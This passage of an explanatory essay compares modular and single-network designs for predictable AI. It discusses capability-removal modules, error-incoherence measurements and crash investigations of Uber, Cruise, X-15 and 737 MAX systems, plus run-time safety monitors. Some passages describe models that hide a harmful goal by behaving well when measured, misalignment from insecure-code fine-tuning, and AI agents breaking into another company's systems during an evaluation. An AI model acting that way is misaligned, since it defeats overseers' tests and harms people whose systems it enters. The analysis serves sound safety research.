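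If the standard model trained for 10,000 steps and matched the tested model's error at step 6,100, the ratio is 0.61. A developer wants a ratio of at least 1 for every subject that should remain and 0 for every subject that should be absent.

The first test used two million short children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics had their own modules, and the other 44 made up the core data. The researchers compared the modular model with five models they had trained separately on filtered data.

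| Compute ratio | Separately filtered models | GRAM |
|---|---|---|
| **Core topics** | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| **Retained special topics, average** | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| **"Alien encounters", when retained** | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| **"A deadline or time limit", when removed** | 0.65 | 0.61 |

One GRAM model therefore came close to matching five filtered ones. But a ratio of 0.61 is well above 0, because a model can learn most of what it needs for a story about a deadline from stories about other things. Prediction error also falls slowly late in training, so a large drop in the ratio can correspond to a small increase in error. If error were proportional to s^(−0.1) after s steps, it would be only about 5 per cent higher at a ratio of 0.61 than at a ratio of 1.

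The second test used an 800-million-parameter model and more realistic data. The core learned from web pages, scientific papers and computer code, while the modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering, which needed five times as much computation. Roland and colleagues then tried to restore each removed subject by fine-tuning the models on about half a million tokens of it. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, whereas a method for erasing knowledge from a finished model lost most of its effect. The researchers note that an attacker with much more data could partly restore a subject even in a filtered model.

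The model was as good at virology with all four modules on as with only the virology module on, although it had never trained with all four on. This gives some support to the premise that test results for separate parts still hold when the parts are combined. A competing method, which adds small adapters to a frozen model, generally got worse when several adapters were active.

GRAM had its clearest advantage over filtering when half the training data had no labels. The average compute ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, because the filtered models learned from every unlabelled virology text. In GRAM, all the modules learned from unlabelled text. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has begun to specialise, it absorbs most of what the model learns from similar text, but they have not tested this directly.

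They also trained models with between 50 million and 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size, and both methods removed subjects more thoroughly in larger models. There is less evidence for the largest models, because the researchers trained only one of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above. At 5 billion, GRAM's result for virology was better than the trend, which they attribute to their training settings.

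All of these tests use the error in predicting text to measure which capabilities a model has, not how predictable its behaviour is. A model without its cybersecurity module should be less able to break into a computer, which is a useful limit. But its core is still a general network, and the experiments do not show whether its actions would be easier to predict. Roland and colleagues also don't know how later fine-tuning would affect the separation. A useful experiment would be to fine-tune one module on insecure code and check whether the misalignment disappears when that module is switched off.

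### Whether failures repeat

Hägele and colleagues measured one kind of predictability, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated runs. They did not vary the models' internal structure, so their results can't show whether modules would make failures more consistent. They mainly tested leading reasoning models from the summer of 2025, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These were Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.

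The models answered multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and responded to questions about safety, such as how they would react to being disconnected. The researchers usually collected at least 30 attempts at each question and sorted the questions by the average length of the model's reasoning or by the number of actions it took. For every model and kind of task, a greater share of the error was inconsistent on questions with longer reasoning or more actions.

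Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so difficulty might explain the pattern. Hägele and colleagues therefore divided the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The longer attempts were noticeably more incoherent but about as accurate. Instructing a model to reason for longer had a much smaller effect, slightly reducing incoherence in all the models except Sonnet 4.

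Critics replied that this comparison doesn't rule out the questions themselves as the cause. A hasty argument may lead to only one plausible wrong answer, while a long one can go wrong in several ways. Attempts with more reasoning would then vary more, whichever model made them. The correlation would still hold, but it would be harder to attribute to the model's reasoning process.

Another objection was that the result is obvious, because longer tasks offer more chances to make random mistakes. But systematic mistakes can build up too. Suppose each step of a task adds a constant error of 0.1 and a random error with variance 1. After 10 steps, the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 10, so incoherence is 0.91. After 1,000 steps, the squared bias is 10,000 and the variance is 1,000, so incoherence is only 0.09. The finding that incoherence rises with length is therefore evidence about the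 kind of errors these models make, though perhaps only at the lengths tested.

As Qwen3 models became larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Increasing the networks' size reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

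The networks behind this last result had only one objective to learn, whereas the training levels in the coin game were consistent with two. The result therefore may not mean that goal misgeneralisation is less likely in large models. Hägele and colleagues expect that if developers specify an objective badly, the resulting bias will come to dominate as models improve and their other errors shrink.

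The sharpest criticism was about the word "incoherence" and what the researchers inferred from it. In ordinary use, an incoherent agent can't pursue a goal effectively, but the paper's measure of incoherence can be high even for a model that almost never fails. Critics also thought the paper overemphasised the cases where larger models were less consistent, since in most of the experiments consistency stayed the same or improved with size.

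One of the researchers accepted that the accompanying blog post had been hasty and partly sloppy. Hägele and colleagues have since revised the post, which now uses the term "error incoherence" and describes its relationship with model size as inconsistent. They still regard the results as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the coherent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. The researcher also argued that companies work to reduce their models' total error, not to change how it divides into bias and variance, so greater ability would not necessarily make the remaining errors more systematic.

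The two sides disagreed most about models that conceal a harmful goal. The researcher pointed out that such a model would consistently reach the wrong outcome, so its failures would count as bias. A critic answered that the model would behave well whenever it was being measured, so the measurement would find no systematic failure. Conditional misalignment gives the critic's point some support, although it doesn't require deliberate concealment. The GPT-4o model trained on one-fifth insecure code gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent when the Python format was used. A repeated-runs test on the ordinary questions would therefore have found almost none of this behaviour.

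## The record of deployed vehicles and aircraft

Researchers can train a simulated arm many times and count how often it fails. For cars and aircraft in use, the most detailed evidence comes from single accidents, which investigators reconstruct from recorded data, sometimes to a hundredth of a second. Investigators can't tell from one accident how often a design fails, but they can tell whether a part broke or whether the parts worked as intended and the combination failed.

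### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published a detailed reconstruction in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

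The driving system worked in stages. It detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), classified each object, predicted its path, and planned the car's motion around the predicted paths. To predict a path, it combined the object's earlier positions with a goal typical of its class. For example, it assumed that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. Whenever the system changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions.

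| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| **5.6** | Vehicle | None |
| **5.2** | Unknown object | Stationary |
| **4.2** | Vehicle | Stationary |
| **3.9** | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| **3.8 to 2.7** | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| **2.6** | Bicycle | Stationary |
| **2.5** | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
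| **1.5** | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| **1.2** | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman in time, and the system reported no sensor or system failures. But working out an object's speed and direction takes at least two positions, and each time the system changed her classification, the predictor had only one. The system therefore treated a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either standing still or following the traffic.

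Each rule has some logic, since a forecast made for a car may be wrong for a bicycle, and most bicycles in a traffic lane travel along it. The rules failed together because the predictor depended on a stable classification and the classifier did not provide one. Uber's designers had also not allowed for people crossing away from a marked crossing, and the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian.

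Losing the history mattered because the car could probably have stopped in time if it had predicted her path correctly and braked at once when it first classified her as a bicycle. From the speeds and distances that NTSB published, the car was then about 48 metres from the point of impact. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop.

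At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system recognised an emergency, and two more rules applied. One suppressed braking for a second while the system checked the hazard, because Uber was worried about violent braking for false alarms. The other allowed maximum braking only if it could prevent the collision altogether. After the one-second delay, the car could not avoid a collision within the permitted limits, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, the maximum permitted braking from the start of the emergency would have reduced this only to about 35 mph, so the failure to predict her path did far more harm than the braking rules.

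The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, a much more specialised controller that detects an imminent collision and brakes. Uber's general system switched it off whenever the car drove itself, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and nobody had designed the brakes to give one system priority if both sent commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the speed of impact to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

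According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the employee's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing causes. The car's design relied on a person to cover its known gaps, and Uber had done too little to keep that person attentive. Afterwards, Uber changed the predictor to keep an object's history when its class changes, allowed maximum braking to reduce the force of a crash, and made Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving.

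The modular design made these repairs easier to find. Investigators could list the outputs of the classifier and the predictor, several per second, because the modules exchanged information in a form that people could read. A single network might have kept track of the woman, but if it had lost her, the reasons would have been much harder to discover. However, readable modules had not helped Uber foresee the problem, even though its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

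### The wrong kind of collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was crossing a junction in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. The Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's lane. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then started again and dragged her about 6 metres.

The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the taxi's data, and Cruise (2024) filed a partly redacted version of Exponent's analysis with a California regulator. The taxi's second movement resulted from a chain of decisions.

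1. The taxi correctly detected that it had hit something. To work out where, its collision detector used the object's tracked position just before the impact.
2. The pedestrian was lying too close to the car for the relevant lidar sensors to see most of her. They could see only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, and the track put her at the side of the taxi. The detector therefore concluded that this was a side collision.
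3. After a frontal collision of this kind, the taxi would have made an emergency stop. After a side collision, its rules told it to pull over in the outermost lane.
4. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane labelled wrongly. It therefore looked for somewhere else to stop.
5. It moved off 1.83 seconds after the impact and reached 7.7 mph.

If the detector had identified a frontal collision, the taxi would have stayed where it was. A correct map would probably also have kept it there, because the software would have detected that the taxi was already in a suitable lane. Neither error seems dangerous by itself. An engineer testing the map might have treated a mislabelled lane edge as a minor fault that would make a few cars stop in slightly odd places.

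Exponent found no hardware or software faults that could have contributed, although the detector clearly gave a wrong answer. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) calls this type of failure a functional insufficiency, meaning that the equipment and code work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. This matters for the argument that tested parts add up to a predictable whole, because an engineer can check whether a part broke its specification only if the specification includes situations like this one, and specifications for perception rarely cover a person thrown from another car.

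The taxi already had some of the information that could have helped. Nearly five seconds before it hit the pedestrian, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But the planner used the predictions only to check whether either of them would enter the taxi's path. No part of the system was designed to check whether two other road users were about to hit each other, and what might happen next.

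Koopman also criticises the taxi for behaving as if it had forgotten her. It tracked her for more than 35 seconds, recorded the Nissan hitting her, and then lost reliable track of her within about a second. It braked in response to an unidentified object in its lane. After its first stop it waited only about a twentieth of a second before moving, too little time for remote monitoring staff to intervene. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

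The two analyses differ in emphasis on whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her initially. Koopman points out that it would have missed her if it had started to brake when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before contact, but it sent the command about half a second later. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Both can be right, since braking in time would have required an almost instantaneous reaction. Koopman's other criticism, which is harder to dismiss, is that the taxi had sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph earlier, while she was walking across its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone before it arrived.

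A simple check on wheel speeds eventually limited the harm. The trapped pedestrian's legs impeded one of the taxi's wheels, and the check detected that this wheel was turning differently from the others. It could not identify a person, but it put the taxi into a degraded mode that brought it to a halt. Without the check, the taxi might have continued for about 30 metres.

### How much testing would have found the fault

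Cruise treated the mistake as a defect in one module. It recalled the collision detector in all 950 of its driverless systems and replaced it with a version that would have kept the taxi stationary (*Equipment Recall Report*, 2023). The new detector would not make the cars more cautious before a crash, though NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, had opened a broader investigation into whether they were cautious enough around pedestrians. That investigation followed two reported crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crossings.

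After reviewing its driving data and running simulations, Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company had driven a little over five million miles in total. If such collisions happen independently at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in m miles is

e^(−rm).

The probability of driving five million miles without such a collision is 61 per cent at the higher rate and 95 per cent at the lower one. At either rate, Cruise was more likely than not to drive that far without discovering the problem. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one in 100 million miles, Cruise would have had to drive about 300 million miles without such a collision, and any important change to the software could have meant starting again.

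Engineers could have tested the detector separately, and much more cheaply, with simulated people lying in front of the car. The modular design would have made this test easy to run, but somebody would still have had to think of it.

### A controller that adjusted itself

Aircraft designers had to choose between flexible and fixed controllers long before cars used neural networks. In the 1960s, the X-15 rocket plane flew to the edge of space. A small movement of its tail had a large effect at low altitude but very little at high altitude, where there is almost no air to push against. One of the three X-15s therefore had an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96, which adjusted the strength of its corrections during flight.

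A simplified calculation shows why this was useful and how it could go wrong. Suppose the aircraft is off course by an amount e, and the controller corrects it once every fraction of a second with a strength, or gain, of k. If q is the effectiveness of the control surfaces, the error after one correction is

(1 − kq) × e.

When kq is 0.5, each correction halves the error. If the aircraft then dives into air where its control surfaces are four times as effective and the gain stays the same, kq rises to 2. Each correction then overshoots by as much as the original error, so the aircraft swings from side to side without settling. At a kq of 2.2, each swing is 20 per cent larger than the one before. The controller has to reduce its gain at least as quickly as the air thickens.

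On 15 November 1967, the aircraft with the adaptive controller broke up and its pilot, Michael Adams, died. According to NASA's *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV*, the trouble began with an electrical disturbance during the climb, which made the aircraft harder to control, and its heading began to drift. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* records that uncontrolled flight began at 230,000 feet (about 70 kilometres) and close to five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from a spin, but the aircraft was then in an upside-down dive. As the air grew thicker, the adaptive system's gain was still too high, and it made the aircraft oscillate by driving the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move.

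A mechanism meant to work at every altitude therefore failed during a transition between altitudes, with the vehicle in an orientation that nobody would have chosen to test. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* describes this as the first and only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. That isn't much evidence about how dangerous such systems are, because few crewed vehicles have used them.

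In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the X–15's behaviour with a detailed simulation of the aircraft and its controller. They also proposed a modern adaptive controller with a mathematical proof of stability. This suggests that an adaptive controller can be predictable in an important respect, since engineers can prove limits on its behaviour without knowing every adjustment it will make. However, such a proof covers only the disturbances and hardware limits in its assumptions.

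### A narrow function with too much authority

The Boeing 737 MAX had the opposite kind of design. Its engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added a function called MCAS, which automatically tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down in certain conditions. MCAS had only this narrow purpose. Its rule was simple compared with any learned controller and relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

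The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor read far too high. MCAS responded as its designers had intended and pushed the nose down. When the pilots corrected the movement, MCAS waited a few seconds and pushed the nose down again. The two crashes killed 346 people.

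In their 2019 report on the Lion Air crash, Indonesia's accident investigators listed the dependence on a single sensor as a contributing factor and criticised Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. A pilot facing several alarms at once may not recognise a fault as quickly as one who is expecting it in a simulator. During development, Boeing had also increased how far the function could move the tail in one activation, from about 0.6 degrees to as much as 2.5 degrees, so that it would work at lower speeds.

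MCAS had few inputs and a clear purpose, so engineers could have predicted exactly how it would respond to a false reading. The behaviour of the whole aircraft would have been harder to predict, because it also depended on the faulty sensor, the repeated activation and two busy pilots. Perrow's theory that complex interactions cause accidents applies here even though MCAS itself was simple.

MCAS had a narrow job but still caused serious harm, because it had so much authority over the tail. Boeing's revised version does almost the same job within firm limits. It compares the two sensors and switches itself off if they disagree by more than a few degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can't move the tail further than the pilots can counteract with the control column.

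### A simple controller in reserve

Designers can place similar limits around a controller that is too complicated to verify. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches between a complex controller that performs well and a simple one that engineers can verify. Sha gave the Boeing 777 as an example of the same principle. Its normal flight controller was sophisticated new software, and its secondary one used control laws from the older 747. Engineers now use the broader term run-time assurance for systems that monitor a running controller and override it when necessary.

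The method depends on two sets of states, safe and recoverable. A state is safe if nothing bad is happening, such as when the robot is still at the top of the stairs. It is recoverable if the simple controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely from that point. A robot one centimetre from the stairs and moving towards them at full speed is safe for the moment but not recoverable.

The monitor checks the machine at intervals of length T. The complex controller may continue only if none of its possible commands could take the machine into an unrecoverable state before the next check. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. If the machine starts in a recoverable state, either it will still be in one at the next check, or the simple controller will have taken over while recovery was possible. The same argument applies at every later check, so the machine stays safe however badly the complex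 controller behaves.

For the delivery robot near the stairs, the simple controller could just brake. Let d be the distance to the stairs, v the robot's speed, a its greatest acceleration and b its braking. The complex controller may keep control only if

d > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

The first two terms are the distance the robot could cover before the next check, and the last is its stopping distance from the highest speed it could have reached by then. If the robot moves at 1 metre per second, can speed up or brake at 1 metre per second squared, and is checked every tenth of a second, the monitor must intervene at about 0.7 metres. The complex controller doesn't appear in the formula, so engineers could replace it with any neural network without proving the result again.

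The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the monitor's information. The monitor needs the robot's position and speed, or at least a limit on how large the errors in them could be. A monitor that used the Tempe car's existing predictions would not have been reliable, because the car predicted a path for the woman that would not lead to a collision. A monitor with its own sensors would have done better. Volvo's emergency braking was a rough version of such a monitor, although it could not guarantee safety.

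The machine also needs a safe action to fall back on, which an aircraft in flight may not have. Cruise's taxi had a fallback, but using it caused further injury because pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car. The taxi had to determine what had happened in the collision to choose between stopping and pulling over, and a simple fallback is meant to avoid such difficult judgements.

### The cost of switching too early

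Engineers who are unsure of the facts have to assume the worst, and each cautious assumption makes the monitor intervene earlier. If the floor near the stairs might be wet, making the robot's braking half as strong, the clear space it needs rises from 0.7 to 1.3 metres. If a person might walk straight towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second while it brakes, it needs about 2.5 metres even on a dry floor. People in a busy corridor pass much closer than that, so the robot would be very safe but would rarely move at full speed and would deliver few parcels.

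Designers can recover some of this flexibility. The robot can slow down when people are near, which helps because its stopping distance falls with the square of its speed. Better sensors and more frequent checks also help. But if the complex controller has a skilful manoeuvre that the monitor can't prove to be recoverable, the monitor will never let the robot use it. The design therefore trades flexibility for predictability, and how much flexibility it loses depends on how closely the recoverable set matches what the machine can do.

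Early intervention also has a drawback for users, who stop trusting a system that interrupts them for no good reason and may switch it off. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have a system that takes control if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Its developers made it wait until almost the last moment so that it would not interfere with pilots who were deliberately flying low. Uber's one-second delay was also meant to reduce false alarms, but it came after the car had already run out of room, whereas the F-16's system waits while recovery is still possible.

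If the complex controller regains control as soon as the robot is back within the permitted distance, the two controllers may keep alternating, much as the earlier robot shuttled to and from its charger. Requiring the robot to be further inside that distance before switching back prevents this, but it also keeps the simple controller in control for longer.

### How three companies divide the work

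Companies that develop automated driving now all use large neural networks, but they describe the division of labour differently.

| Company | Learned driving system | Explicit structure around it |
|---|---|---|
| **Waymo** | Components that exchange learned encodings and can train together | Readable lists of objects and road features, and a separate check on planned paths |
| **Tesla** | One network from camera images to driving commands | Readable outputs that engineers can use to inspect the network, and a human driver who supervises |
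| **Mobileye** | Several learned systems with different methods and sensors | Rules for combining them and a formula for safe distances |

Waymo describes its design in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) as a combination of modular and end-to-end methods. End-to-end training adjusts all the components together to improve the final driving, so they are not as independent as Simon's insulated rooms. But engineers can still check the readable lists, as they could check the recorded classifications in Tempe.

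Tesla went furthest towards a single network. It said in the release notes for version 12 of its driver-assistance software that one end-to-end network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving on city streets. Using a single network removes boundaries where information can get lost, such as the one between Uber's classifier and predictor. It also removes many of the places where an engineer could add a specific rule or test one decision separately.

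Mobileye argues for keeping such boundaries. In one of its arrangements, a guardian checks the primary system's judgement, and a fallback takes over if the guardian rejects it. The result is wrong only if at least two of the three are wrong. If each is wrong 1 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the combination fails about 0.03 per cent of the time. A shared blind spot would remove this advantage, as with the two obstacle detectors described earlier, so Mobileye tries to make its systems different. Its formula for safe following distances has the same form as the robot's stopping rule, but also allows for the braking of the car in front.

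All three accounts come from the companies themselves, and the names they use don't show how separate the parts are in operation. None of the companies has published ablation results that would let outsiders compare the designs.

Regulators have recorded problems with both mixed and end-to-end designs. In 2025, Waymo recalled software after its cars had low-speed collisions with gates and chains, and again after cars drove past stopped school buses. In October 2025, federal regulators opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the company's driver-assistance software had run red lights or entered the wrong lane. An investigation does not establish a defect. Mobileye mainly supplies carmakers, so its record is harder to separate from theirs.

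These cases involve basic road rules, and they happened after the cars had driven very long distances. Regulators classify a defect by what the car does, such as passing a school bus, and do not usually establish whether a perception module missed the bus's signals, a planner gave them too little weight, or a single network never learned the rule. The public record of these cases is therefore much less informative about architecture than the reports on Tempe and San Francisco.

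### Why crash rates don't isolate the architecture

Comparing companies' crash rates can be misleading because the companies drive on different roads. This alone can make the safer company's cars appear more dangerous. The following figures are invented, and the rates are crashes per million miles.

| | Rate in cities | Rate on motorways | Share of miles in cities | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
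| **Design A** | 2.0 | 0.5 | 90% | 1.85 |
| **Design B** | 3.0 | 0.6 | 10% | 0.84 |

Design A is safer on both kinds of road, but its overall rate is more than twice as high because it does most of its driving in cities. Weather, time of day and speed limits can have the same effect.

Human supervision also distorts the comparison. Suppose a supervised car makes ten dangerous errors per million miles, and the supervisor prevents 95 per cent of the resulting crashes. The car will have half a crash per million miles. A driverless car that makes only one such error over the same distance will have up to one crash. The supervised car looks safer although its controller makes ten times as many errors. The presence of a person in the driver's seat is also a poor measure of supervision, because that person may be looking away, as the supervisor was in Tempe.

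Reporting rules also differ. In the United States, companies must report minor crashes of driverless cars that they would not have to report for cars with driver assistance. A company that records every minor crash will appear to have more crashes than one that learns only about serious ones. In August 2025, federal regulators opened an inquiry into late crash reports from Tesla.

Researchers can correct for some of these differences. Kusano and colleagues (2025), for example, compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities, and found that Waymo had substantially fewer crashes involving injuries. This is useful evidence about whether Waymo's service is safer than human driving, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the architecture, because Waymo's cars also have more sensors than a human driver, detailed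 maps and a maintenance crew, and they operate only in a restricted area.

To isolate the effect of the architecture, a company would have to run two controllers in the same type of car, with the same sensors, training data, roads and supervision. Even then, if one design has two crashes per million miles and the other has one, five million miles with each would produce about ten crashes and five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Twenty million miles with each would produce about 40 and 20, which would be fairly convincing. Fatal crashes are so much rarer that comparing them directly would take billions of miles.

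Simulation can supply more miles, and it lets engineers replace one component while keeping everything else the same. But the simulated road users have to react realistically to each controller, and the simulation has to include events as strange as a pedestrian thrown from the next lane. The record for software agents is no better. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation in July 2026. That was a failure of a general system, but nobody had compared the system's internal structure with any alternative.
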